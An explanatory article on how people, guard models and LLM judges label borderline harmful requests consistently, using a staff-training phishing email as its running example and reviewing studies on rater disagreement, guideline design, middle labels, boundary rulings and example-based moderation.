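# Labelling borderline harmful requests consistently across raters, training rounds and classifiers

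## What makes a request borderline, and what consistency means

Harm labelling means marking requests to an AI system as harmful or acceptable. People and models both do this, usually working from a *guideline*, a set of written instructions and definitions. They agree on most requests but disagree on *borderline requests*, which competent raters working carefully may label either harmful or acceptable.

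Phishing, the sending of fake messages to get people to hand over passwords or money, provides examples of acceptable, harmful and borderline requests. "What is phishing?" is clearly acceptable. "Write a message that tricks my neighbour into giving me her bank password" is clearly harmful because it involves stealing from a specific person. "Write a realistic phishing email for staff training" is borderline. Companies do send their employees fake phishing emails to see who clicks and to teach them not to. But an email realistic enough for training would also work on a stranger, and nobody reading the request can check which use the sender intends.

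In *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), each set contains a benign, a malicious and a "dual-use" prompt on one topic, and human raters confirmed that the dual-use prompt had plausible benign and malicious uses. The instructions in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) use a five-point scale, from obviously harmful wording to wording that easily allows an innocent reading. Under these instructions, a classifier may judge a prompt at the midpoint either harmful or harmless.

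### Who labels, and what the labels are for

A *rater* is a person who assigns labels under a guideline. Some raters are paid strangers, like the 100 people recruited online for *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), who each scored the same 150 prompts for harm. Others are students or specialists. The six raters for *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) were university students with some coursework in language processing, and they spent a median of 57 seconds per prompt.

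A *guard model* is a classifier trained to flag harmful requests or responses. Llama Guard and WildGuard are two public examples. An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose language model that is given a guideline and labels requests. Both can do the raters' work much faster.

Developers use the labels to train and test guard models and to decide what an assistant refuses. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) add in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that labels also supply reward signals during the assistant's training. A guard model typically runs on every request a user sends, so a label that a student gave the staff-training email in under a minute can help determine whether an assistant will write that email for any security trainer.

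The quality of these filters now affects when companies release models. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage at length. Such a classifier has to classify requests like the training email as harmful or not, and it can only be as consistent on them as the labels used to build it.

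### Unclear to whom?

There are two ways to find borderline requests, and they find different ones. One is to look for requests that people disagree about. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each of several thousand prompts, from fully benign to unambiguously harmful, and picked 150 prompts, most of them from the middle of the range. Raters scored these from 0 to 100, with a question about the weather in Seattle as the example of 0 and a question about trafficking children as the example of 100. They disagreed most about prompts at the middle-to-high levels of harm. One prompt that split the raters was a question about which objects the academic literature on self-harm mentions most often.

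The other way is to look for prompts that classifiers score as uncertain. Ferrao and colleagues trained three small models on an existing dataset, WildGuardMix, and kept the prompts to which the models together gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Human raters then labelled these prompts on a four-point scale. On the prompts that several people had labelled, about 24% of all pairs of labels were both "completely harmful" and about 16% were both "completely safe". So roughly four times in ten, two people had no doubt about a prompt that the classifiers had scored as uncertain. An elaborate cover story or an alarming word can make a request hard for a model to classify even when a person finds it easy to judge. For that reason, the definition of a borderline request is based on people's judgements.

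### Why raters disagree

Oesterling and colleagues separate three sources of disagreement: raters misunderstand the task or make mistakes, the policy is ambiguous, or raters hold different values. They argue that the usual remedy, a majority vote, treats all three alike, though each needs a different response. For requests, it helps to add two more sources: raters don't know why the person is asking, or they lack relevant knowledge.

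**The rule is silent or vague.** Suppose a guideline bans "help with fraud". That covers a request for a neighbour's bank password, but it doesn't settle whether a model may write a scam email for training. One rater will see teaching material where another sees a ready-made scam. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a ban on "offensive language" that leaves open whether a teacher may quote some. Of all the causes, a better rule removes this one most directly. Adding one sentence about training material, called a *boundary ruling*, would settle the email case.

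**The purpose is unknown.** Labelling instructions can't tell raters why someone sent a request, but they can settle what raters should assume, and existing instructions differ on this. Ferrao and colleagues told their raters to infer intent only from the prompt and to assume nothing about motives beyond what the text supports. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) tells raters to consider the likely intent and consequences, and lets them call a request malicious even when it looks innocent. A rater following Ferrao and colleagues would treat the training email as a request for training material, while one following *Let Them Down Easy!* may suspect that "staff training" is a pretext. Either set of instructions might get its raters to agree with each other, but the two groups could settle on opposite labels.

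Records from online forums suggest that this cause is common. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied 4.3 million decisions by moderators in 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators had disputed about one case in seven. Trolling, which moderators have to judge by the writer's intent, made up almost 10% of the disputed cases and about 5% of the rest. The one-in-seven figure includes some cases that were hardly differences of opinion. Nearly half of the disputed actions belonged to cases involving a bot, and often a keyword filter had removed a harmless comment and a person had restored it.

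**The rater lacks knowledge.** Someone who has never heard of simulated phishing may well take "staff training" for a cover story. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares individual raters' scores for pairs of prompts with the same meaning. One rater scored a request for overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 out of 100 for harm, and a reworded version 0. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the gap to surface wording, but a rater who did not know what the technical terms meant could give the same two scores. A rule helps such a rater only if it includes the missing fact. Otherwise, the remedy is a background note or a different rater.

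**The rater is careless, or has misread the task.** A tired rater might label a request harmful just because it contains the word "phishing". Checks and training address this kind of error, but rewording the rule won't. Other raters misread the task. Oesterling and colleagues reanalysed a dataset of 350 conversations, each rated by 123 people, and found that some raters had marked a conversation unsafe because the *user* had behaved badly, although the task was to judge the model's reply. Clearer instructions would probably have prevented this. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistent ratings persist even among raters who pass attention checks, so carelessness doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

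**The raters hold different values.** Two people can fully understand simulated phishing, interpret the rule identically, and still label a request differently because one thinks an assistant should never write a convincing deception and the other thinks the training justifies it. Expertise does not resolve this kind of disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists failed to reach a reliable consensus on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate, and attributes the disagreement to their professional frameworks and norms.

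It is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from values. Li and colleagues found that raters with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm scores, and that raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. These and other rater traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when combinations of traits were included, while features of the prompts explained 27%. But most of the variation in scores is the difference between mild prompts and terrible ones, so traits may explain a larger share of the disagreement over any single prompt.

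When raters disagree about values, a rule can still make their labels agree, because raters can apply a ruling they would not have chosen. Whoever writes the rule decides which values the labels follow. Oesterling and colleagues concede that the line between vagueness and values is blurry, because clarifying a vague policy often requires someone to make a moral choice.

### Four kinds of consistency

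"Consistent" can mean at least four things when people say it of labels.

*Consistency between raters* means that different people give the same request the same label. In Ferrao and colleagues' study, raters showed moderate agreement on prompts chosen for being difficult, scoring 0.55 when their answers were reduced to safe or harmful. A score of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

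*Consistency within one rater* means that a person gives a request the same label on another day, or when it is worded slightly differently. Ghafouri and colleagues found one person who had scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Those scores were for quality, and people may have no real opinion about the quality of a greeting. The researchers also compared the harm scores that the same rater had given to equivalent prompts, and in 16.7% of comparisons the scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100. This figure rests on just three pairs of prompts, so it is stronger evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

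*Consistency between labelling rounds* concerns the whole set of labels. A *labelling round* is one cycle of selecting requests, labelling them and training a classifier on the labels. Labels can shift between rounds when the team changes, even if no rater has changed their mind. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new rater joined for the third round and marked 66.7% of the items as stigmatising, while the two returning raters marked 30.0% and 24.7%.

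Two labelling rounds can also disagree on many prompts while producing similar totals. When Ferrao and colleagues' raters relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, 27.5% of the prompts changed label, with 15.2% going from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. The overall share of harmful prompts rose by only about three points, so a team tracking that share alone would have missed most of the change. A classifier trained on the new labels scored slightly better on outside tests than one trained on the old labels (0.811 against 0.800 on a measure that counts both missed harms and false alarms).

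*Consistency between classifiers* means that two guard models, two LLM judges or two versions of one model give the same request the same label. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models from 2024 and 2025 judge chatbot answers about drugs and weapons. Every pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20% of the answers, including pairs from the same developer. The dataset has no detailed guideline, which may account for part of the disagreement.

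A set of labels can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose that a guideline counts phishing emails for staff training as acceptable, and that raters label the request in two rounds:

| Pattern | Round 1 | Round 2 | Do raters agree within a round? | Is each rater steady? | Do the rounds match? | Are the labels correct under the guideline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing split | A: acceptable; B: harmful | A: acceptable; B: harmful | No | Yes | Yes | Only A's |
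| Joint shift | A and B: acceptable | A and B: harmful | Yes | No | No | Only in round 1 |
| New team | A and B: acceptable | C and D: harmful | Yes | Unknown, nobody labelled twice | No | Only in round 1 |
| Shared error | A and B: harmful | A and B: harmful | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

When every rater makes the same mistake, their labels agree perfectly and are all wrong. Two guard models trained on those labels would probably agree too, and both would block the email. Comparing labels with each other cannot expose this kind of mistake. Someone has to check them against the guideline, and even that fails if the guideline is wrong about what does harm.

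Ghafouri and colleagues describe how a single rater can be consistent but measure something other than what the developers wanted, for example by always taking "helpful" to mean "informative". Such a rater will pass any test of consistency.

There is also some evidence that selecting for consistent raters moves the boundary. In the same study, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half, and dropping the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's harm label on 18.6% of prompts. The stricter raters were not necessarily right. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves, so part of the link may come from the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on the filtered labels would be better. A team that kept only its most consistent raters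 might end up refusing the training email more often, regardless of its guideline.

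## Writing a guideline that decides the borderline cases

A guideline's writer has to decide whose judgement the labels record, what raters are labelling, which labels they can choose from, and which borderline cases the guideline should name and settle.

### A stated rule or the rater's own view

A guideline can ask raters for their opinion, or tell them to apply a stated rule even if they disagree with it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first *descriptive* labelling and the second *prescriptive* labelling. For the staff-training email, a descriptive question would be "Do you think an assistant should write this?" and a prescriptive one would be "Does this request meet the guideline's definition of fraud?"

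To compare the two, they gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. All the posts were borderline, because three earlier raters had split two to one on each. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" One of these two had detailed criteria to consult and was told to set personal feelings aside, while the other had only a one-sentence definition.

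| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 74% | 0.20 |
| Apply a one-sentence definition | 73% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed criteria | 94% | 0.78 |

Giving raters the one-sentence definition worked no better than asking for their opinions. The disagreements within each group also tended to be about the same posts, so raters with the definition were probably falling back on their own views.

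Descriptive labels are useful for finding out what people think, such as whether users would find a refusal reasonable, and they can turn up concerns that a guideline's writer has missed. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues collected 5,372 comments from 637 people rating AI-generated images for harm. The form offered categories such as bias, sexual content and violence, but people also wrote about fear, distorted faces and images that didn't match the prompt. Raters generally expected an image to harm other people more than it harmed them. Raters asked only "Is this harmful?" therefore have to decide for themselves whose harm to consider.

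But Röttger and colleagues estimate that collecting a representative spread of opinions takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. It is also hard to tell whether two raters differ because they hold different opinions or because one made a mistake.

Prescriptive labels suit a team that needs a model to apply one policy. If raters disagree, either someone has misapplied the rule or the rule has a gap, and the team can fix either problem. Outsiders can also read the rule and object to it. But the writer has to pick one view and may overlook those of people who weren't consulted. Röttger and colleagues warn most strongly against mixing prescriptive labelling with surveying raters' opinions, since the resulting labels do neither. They cite a hate speech guideline with eleven criteria, one of which was whether a post uses a "problematic" hashtag.

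Some researchers train models on the full spread of raters' opinions, but a filter has to either block the training email or let it through, so the guideline for a filter has to be prescriptive.

### Request, response or conversation

A rater could label the request for the training email, the assistant's reply, or the whole exchange. If the assistant refuses a harmful request, the request is still harmful but the reply is not.

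Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how often labels on requests disagree with labels on replies. They had seven models answer 6,000 prompts from four public datasets, which gave 41,944 usable pairs of prompt and response. The datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 509 of the 6,000 (8.5%) drew a harmful response from any model. Exactly one model responded harmfully to 159 of those 509 prompts, and all seven did to 18. The prompt's label matched the response's label in about half of the pairs, hardly better than chance.

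Definitions explain part of the gap. Most of the "malicious" prompts came from datasets of *prompt injections*, which try to override a model's instructions and don't have to ask for anything dangerous. The sources add up to 3,178 malicious prompts, of which only 520 came from AdvBench, a collection of plainly harmful instructions. The seven models were also fairly small, and a single LLM judge labelled almost all the responses. Labelling replies still leaves borderline cases, since two people who checked 1,050 pairs agreed on 93% of them, but one marked 161 responses as harmful and the other only 103.

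A team has to label replies again when the model changes, because those labels describe what one model did. Labels on requests can still be used with a new model, but the rater has to imagine what some model might write. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) reports that public datasets contradict each other more about requests than about replies. It suggests this is because some dataset makers let borderline requests through and trust the model to answer safely, while others stop anything risky before it reaches the model.

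OpenAI has moved its rules towards judging the reply. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same technical details about igniting firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more threatening. The test under the older policy was whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing, while the newer test is whether the reply would give "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A broad overview of how car thieves work is allowed, but actionable instructions are not. A user who announces a harmful purpose is still refused, even for general information. In a comparison of two models that differed only in this part of their training, the one trained with the newer approach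 answered dual-use requests more safely and was about as safe on malicious ones.

Under OpenAI's newer policy, raters have less need to guess whether the person asking for the training email is honest. Instead, they judge how much the finished email would help a scammer, which doesn't depend on who asked for it. Raters can disagree about that too. One may think a polished email saves a scammer hours, while another thinks scammers already have plenty of such emails.

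Labelling the whole conversation gives raters more evidence. If a user asks for a training email and then wants it addressed to a landlord, the second message changes how the first one reads. But if raters give the exchange a single label, they can attribute harm to the wrong party. In *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), twelve raters labelled whole dialogues, so a harmful request followed by a polite refusal could count as unsafe. To label the replies separately, the researchers had three language models re-examine every reply in the dialogues that people had marked unsafe.

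### Intent and content

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, keep the whole conversation but give it two labels. *Intent* records whether someone is trying to cause or obtain harm. *Content* records whether harmful material appears anywhere in the conversation. The phishing requests would fill all four combinations:

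| | No harmful content | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| **No harmful intent** | The user asks what phishing is and gets an explanation | The user asks for a staff-training email and gets a convincing one |
| **Harmful intent** | The user asks for a message to steal a neighbour's password and the assistant refuses | The user makes the same request and the assistant complies |

Two raters may disagree about the training email only because they have one label to give. One looks at the user, who seems honest, and the other looks at the email, which would fool a stranger. With separate labels for intent and content, they might agree on both.

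The company running the system then chooses which label to act on. Berlin and Swanda give the examples of a public chatbot that only needs to keep harmful material from its users, and a business that wants to record harmful intent so its security team can investigate repeat offenders. Someone still has to decide what the chatbot does with the training email, but they can decide once instead of leaving it to each rater.

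### Two labels, a middle label or a scale

If the only labels are "acceptable" and "harmful", every rater has to choose one of them for the training email. Some teams add a label in between. Ghosh and colleagues offered "Needs Caution" for cases without enough context to decide, and raters could also use it when they were unsure. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses "controversial" for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. The training email could be labelled "Needs Caution" because nobody knows who is asking, or "controversial" because a security company would want it written and the operator of a homework app would not.

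The Qwen Team produced the "controversial" labels mostly with models. They split their training data in half. On each half, they trained a strict and a lenient classifier by varying the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Each pair labelled the half it had not seen, and any item that the two classifiers labelled differently became "controversial". People may find some of those items clear, as Ferrao and colleagues' raters often did with prompts that classifiers had scored as uncertain.

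The advantage of a middle label is that one classifier can serve two policies. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode that treats controversial items as unsafe and a loose mode that treats them as safe. The Qwen Team compared it with a version trained on two labels, using F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed harms and false alarms:

| Test set | Two labels only | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
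| ToxicChat (permissive labels) | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation (permissive labels) | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis (strict labels) | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |

Choosing the right mode raises scores by up to ten points on the first three test sets, and choosing the wrong one lowers them by up to eleven. The middle label therefore helps only if a company already knows which policy it wants.

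With a middle label, raters also have to agree on two boundaries instead of one, between acceptable and controversial and between controversial and harmful. For example, Ana might label the training email acceptable while Ben and Carla label it harmful, so the majority label is harmful. Given a middle label, Ben switches to it, and the three raters now have three different labels. If the team later counts the middle label as acceptable, the majority label becomes acceptable, even though nobody has changed their mind about phishing. Ghosh and colleagues counted "Needs Caution" as safe in all the experiments they report, so a rater who chose it out of doubt was in effect voting to let the request through.

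A middle label needs a definition as precise as those of the other labels, such as "Use this label only if the answer depends on a fact that the conversation doesn't contain", which raters can check. If the definition is "Use this label if you are unsure", raters will give every hard case that label, and someone will still have to decide those cases later.

Graded scales go further because they can show that a violation is mild, which two labels cannot. During training, Yuan and colleagues score each reply for safety (*s*) and helpfulness (*h*), both from 0 to 1, and reward the model with *h* × *s*. A convincing phishing email that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety would earn 0.5. A reply that offers a plan for running the training exercise, at 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, would earn 0.7, so the model would learn to prefer the plan. When they evaluated their finished models,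 however, they required a verdict of safe or unsafe on every reply, including the borderline ones.

Raters also need to know what the numbers mean. A score of 50 for the training email could mean "somewhat harmful" or "an even chance of being very harmful". Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* that language models give unreliable scores when asked directly for a number. They had a model first describe what an answer at each level from 0 to 6 would look like, and then matched real answers to the descriptions. Human raters could use the same kind of description.

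### Boundary rulings

A guideline can settle all of this and still not decide whether the training email is acceptable. That takes a boundary ruling. A guideline entry containing one might read:

A guideline on fraudulent messages can define a harmful request as one that asks for a message that would trick someone into giving up money, a password or access to an account. Raters should label a request harmful only if (1) the user wants a message that is ready to send, or wants to improve one, (2) the message would work by deceiving the person who reads it, and (3) nothing in the conversation indicates that the reader, or the reader's employer, has agreed to the deception. Questions about how phishing works are acceptable, and so are requests to check whether a message is genuine. A request for a simulated phishing email for staff training is also acceptable, because employers run these exercises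 with realistic emails. Raters cannot check who is asking, so they should take the stated purpose as true unless another part of the conversation contradicts it.

A rater can then work through new requests one element at a time:

| Request | Label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Explain why people fall for phishing emails | Acceptable | The user isn't asking for a message |
| Write a realistic phishing email | Harmful | All three elements are present |
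| Write a realistic phishing email for staff training | Acceptable | The boundary ruling covers it |
| Write a phishing email for staff training, addressed to my landlord | Harmful | The recipient contradicts the stated purpose |
| Write a phishing email for staff training that will get past spam filters | Undecided | Trainers and scammers both want the email to arrive |

A scammer could get around this ruling just by adding the words "for staff training". Raters would label that request consistently, and the scammer would get the email. A stricter team could rule on the reply instead, and allow only emails from an invented company with a placeholder where the link would go. Raters could apply either ruling consistently, so the team can't use consistency to choose between them.

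The "reason" line is for cases the writer didn't foresee. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) notes that legislatures leave a record of why they passed a law, which helps courts interpret it, while the rules developers write for AI models usually come without one. The researchers tested two remedies borrowed from law on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They rewrote the rules that a panel of models interpreted differently, and they told the models how to interpret rules, much as courts follow set principles for reading statutes. Both remedies made the panel's judgements more consistent. The paper also notes that lawmakers sometimes leave a rule broad on purpose so it can adapt to circumstances they can't predict. A long list of rulings gives up some of that flexibility.

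### How far detailed rulings can go: the Cisco study

Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, tested guidelines that contain many such rulings. They wrote one document for each type of harm. The one for harassment is over 300 lines long and includes required elements, exclusions, worked examples, past edge cases and a statement of how readily to flag when in doubt. For comparison, they used a one-paragraph definition of each category.

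People and AI wrote the documents together. When a person pointed out a wrong label, a model revised the text and checked it for contradictions. The researchers then had models from different companies label real conversations. When the models disagreed, an AI tool traced the disagreement to a passage and proposed a change, which a person accepted or rejected.

In one experiment, four human raters used the full documents to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The researchers compared three of the raters with three leading models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) by counting how often each trio was not unanimous about intent.

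| Category | Three people, splits per 1,000 | Three models, splits per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The models were more consistent than the people in every category, but the gap was large only for non-violent crime, where the people split on 118 conversations and the models on 33. Many of the human splits may come from a single misunderstanding. The researchers list about 100 requests similar to "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?" on which only one of the four raters flagged a crime, although the document names piracy as a crime. If that rater was among the three counted, those requests account for about 100 of the 118 splits, and one reminder about piracy might have prevented most of them.

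The human raters also had a harder task than the models, which judged one category per call. They tended to file a conversation under one category and then not flag it under another, even when both applied. Asking raters about one category at a time might help them too.

The other experiment compared models with each other on WildChat conversations. Six models labelled each conversation twice, once with the paragraph and once with the long document. The researchers reported a reduction in disagreement of "up to 57×". That number comes from one cell of their results, which compares GPT-5.4 Mini with Opus 4.6 on harassing intent. Other cells improved far less:

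| Model compared with Opus 4.6 | What they labelled | Disagreements per 1,000 with the paragraph | With the long document | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Harassment, intent | 22.9 | 0.4 | 57 times |
| GPT-5.4 | Harassment, content | 47.2 | 1.5 | 31 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Non-violent crime, intent | 6.2 | 1.4 | 4 times |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Non-violent crime, intent | 7.2 | 2.8 | 2.6 times |
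| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hate speech, content | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 times |

Disagreement fell in all thirty comparisons. The median reduction was a little over fivefold, which is good but much smaller than the headline figure. The 0.4 also has a margin of error of 0.3, so the 57 could easily have been much higher or lower.

Part of the reduction may come from models flagging less, since two models that flag almost nothing will seldom disagree. The harassment document instructs models to flag only when every required element is unmistakably present, and as few as 16 of the sampled conversations counted as harassment under it.

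Agreement also doesn't show that the labels are right. The first version of the harassment document excluded political criticism, so labels based on it missed 17 HarmBench requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians. After revision, the F1 score on HarmBench rose from 0.47 to 0.65 out of 1, but the labels still missed 48% of the harassing requests. The models may also share biases from similar training data, which would make them agree regardless of the guideline.

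Berlin and Swanda ran each model once per conversation, so they didn't measure how often a model contradicts itself. They argue that variation within a model can't be larger than variation between models, but they concede that a model can change its label on borderline cases between runs. Their employer sells systems of this kind. They have not released the documents, because they contain detailed descriptions of harmful behaviour, so other researchers can copy the method but can't check these results.

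Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Zhang and colleagues gave three leading 2025 models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document on how its models should behave, and asked them whether various answers complied with it. Each pair of models agreed only about 70% of the time, and chance-corrected agreement was 0.42. The scenarios were harder than ordinary conversations because the researchers designed them to set good principles against each other. Still, the result suggests that length alone is not enough and that a guideline needs rulings on the cases raters meet.

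*PROBE* (2026) reports a test in which people followed written rules better than a model did. Two people checked 208 cases against four written policies for AI agents and disagreed about one case. An LLM judge agreed with them about as often as expected by chance, and on one policy rated critical, every violation it reported was a false alarm. Both people had helped write the paper and knew the policies well, and a stronger judge might have done better. But ordinary online workers in Röttger and colleagues' study also agreed closely once they had detailed criteria. It seems safer to conclude that people and models can both apply a detailed rule, and that a team should test whichever it plans to use.

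### How suspicious to be

Even with the long documents, three leading models still gave conflicting labels 191 times on the WildChat conversations, counting intent and content separately. Berlin and Swanda read a sample of these disputes and found that in most, each model had based its label on a real passage in the document rather than making a mistake, and the passages led to different labels. A person could settle these disputes only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

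One user asked how to build a botnet, a network of remotely controlled computers, on their own machines "for learning", and wanted it to be as hard to detect as possible. Opus 4.6 treated the request as an educational project, while the other five models treated it as preparation for a crime. The document allows any "plausible lawful purpose" but doesn't specify whether wanting to avoid detection makes the purpose implausible.

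Raters who agree about the harm, the benefit and the meaning of every word in the guideline can still give opposite labels if they differ in how many requesters they assume are scammers. If a team thinks that helping one scammer does twenty times as much harm as turning away one honest trainer, an assistant should write the training email only if fewer than 1 in 21 of the people who ask for it are scammers. A rater who assumes that 1 in 100 are scammers will accept the request, and one who assumes 1 in 10 will reject it.

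Berlin and Swanda tried to control this by giving each document a general level of caution, such as "high" or "moderate", but models given the same level still resolved the same edge cases differently. A more specific instruction might work better. Under the phishing entry, raters take the stated purpose as true unless something contradicts it, so they share one assumption about the user instead of each making their own guess. The writer can then list what counts as a contradiction, such as a recipient outside the company. A request to get past spam filters might also count, but a company testing its own filters could ask for the same thing, so the writer has to decide which way to label it and add another ruling.

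## Choosing clear examples and using past decisions

A guideline can show raters where the boundary lies as well as describe it, usually by including *anchor examples*, which are clear cases with fixed labels on either side of the boundary. For phishing, "What is phishing?" could be the acceptable anchor, and the request for a message to steal a neighbour's bank password could be the harmful one. These anchors are easy to choose because everyone agrees on their labels, but for the same reason they don't help raters decide how to label the training email.

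### What anchors leave open

Suppose a team can rate the severity of every request from 0 to 10, and gives its raters two clear examples, an acceptable request at 2 and a harmful one at 9. One rater flags everything from 4 upwards and another flags everything from 7 upwards. Both label the examples correctly, but they disagree on every request from 4 to just below 7. Adding clear examples at 1 or 10 would not change this.

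Now suppose the team rules that one request at 5 is acceptable and another at 6 is harmful. The stricter rater has to stop flagging requests at 5 or below, and the more lenient one has to start flagging at 6, so they can disagree only about requests between 5 and 6. If two raters each pick a cut-off at random in the gap between the examples, and requests fall evenly along the scale, they will disagree on average on about 23% of requests when the examples are at 2 and 9, and on about 3% when they are at 5 and 6.

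Examples at 5 and 6 are harder to get because someone has to decide them first. A *precedent* is an earlier decision on a real case, often a borderline one, that raters use to decide a new case.

Some evidence suggests that people learn more from examples near the boundary. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) reports on six labelling tasks for paid online workers. Workers who received examples almost always labelled more accurately than those who received none, and ambiguous examples worked better than randomly chosen ones. But workers who received only a short tag naming each ambiguous concept did better than those who also received a picture. A single example can mislead if people take the wrong lesson from it, and the paper suggests that a more representative picture, or several, might have solved this.

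### Similar in what way?

A severity scale treats requests as if they differed in only one way. In practice, a rater might consider both how usable the requested text would be and how suspicious the stated purpose is. Scored from 0 to 10 on each, the phishing requests might look like this:

| Request | Usable detail | Suspicious purpose |
|---|---|---|
| What is phishing? (acceptable anchor) | 1 | 1 |
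| Write a message that tricks my neighbour into giving me her bank password (harmful anchor) | 9 | 9 |
| Write a realistic phishing email for staff training | 9 | 1 |

The training email differs from the acceptable anchor by 8 points in detail and from the harmful anchor by 8 points in purpose. If both features count equally, it is equally far from both anchors. If detail counts double, the email is 16 points from the acceptable anchor and 8 from the harmful one, so a rater would label it harmful. If purpose counts double instead, the distances swap and a rater would label it acceptable. Two raters who weight the features differently could therefore both follow the instruction "use the label of the closest anchor" and give different labels.

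Precedents have the same problem. Suppose the team rules that the training email is acceptable, and the next user wants a realistic phishing email to test whether their flatmates would fall for it. One rater sees another harmless test, while another sees a deception that no employer has approved. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes the same difficulty in courts, where several rules can fit the earlier cases equally well and a judge has to choose between them by considering justice or policy. But judges also write down their reasons for later judges to use. If the team records that the training email is acceptable "because the employer has agreed to the deception", a rater can see that the flatmates' case is different.

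Models can help write such reasons. The system in *CHAIRO* (2026) produces cases similar to the one under review, and then a second model writes an explicit rule from what the cases have in common. A person still needs to check the rule, since a different one might fit the same cases. Once the same reason has settled several requests, the team can add it to the guideline as a boundary ruling.

### Rules against examples: the Bluesky benchmark

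If examples can teach a boundary, a team might wonder whether it needs detailed rules at all. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared the two in September 2026 on posts from the social network Bluesky. Their benchmark has 4,000 posts in four equal sets:

| Set | How the researchers chose the posts | Share that human reviewers judged harmful |
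|---|---|---|
| Random | At random from all posts | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Posts that Bluesky had labelled as violations | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts most similar to the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | Posts from verified organisations | 0% |

Two of the researchers labelled every post, and a third settled most of their disagreements. The first two agreed well, with a chance-corrected score of 0.81.

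In the rules condition, models received Bluesky's label definitions, its community guidelines and detailed rules for each label, about 3,000 words in total. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers reconstructed the detailed rules, largely from the documentation of an image classifier the platform uses. In the examples condition, models received the label definitions and ten past posts for each of nine types of violation, plus ten safe posts. The researchers chose the violating posts in one of three ways: at random, by taking the most *prototypical* posts for each label (those closest to the label's average), or by taking the posts most similar to the one under review. They found the prototypical and similar posts using an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a post's content, so that similar posts have similar numbers.

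Prototypical examples worked best for most models. The most similar examples caused a great deal of over-flagging, as the results for ten models on the random posts show:

| Examples | Share of harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|
| Prototypical | 13.6% |
| Random | 17.2% |
| Most similar | 28.7% |

Much of this came from one label, "rude". The models wrongly labelled posts rude 1,247 times with the most similar examples and 523 times with prototypical ones. Majumdar and colleagues suspect that the similar examples led models to label posts by surface features, such as a swear word, rather than by whether the post attacked anyone. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception and made few false alarms with any kind of example.

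Even the best examples gave little or no advantage over rules, and they cost more:

| Model | F1 with rules | F1 with prototypical examples | Cost of labelling the benchmark, rules → examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.59 | $41 → $113 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.41 | 0.42 | $63 → $2,001 |
| Gemma 4 (open weights) | 0.52 | 0.47 | About 6.5 times slower |

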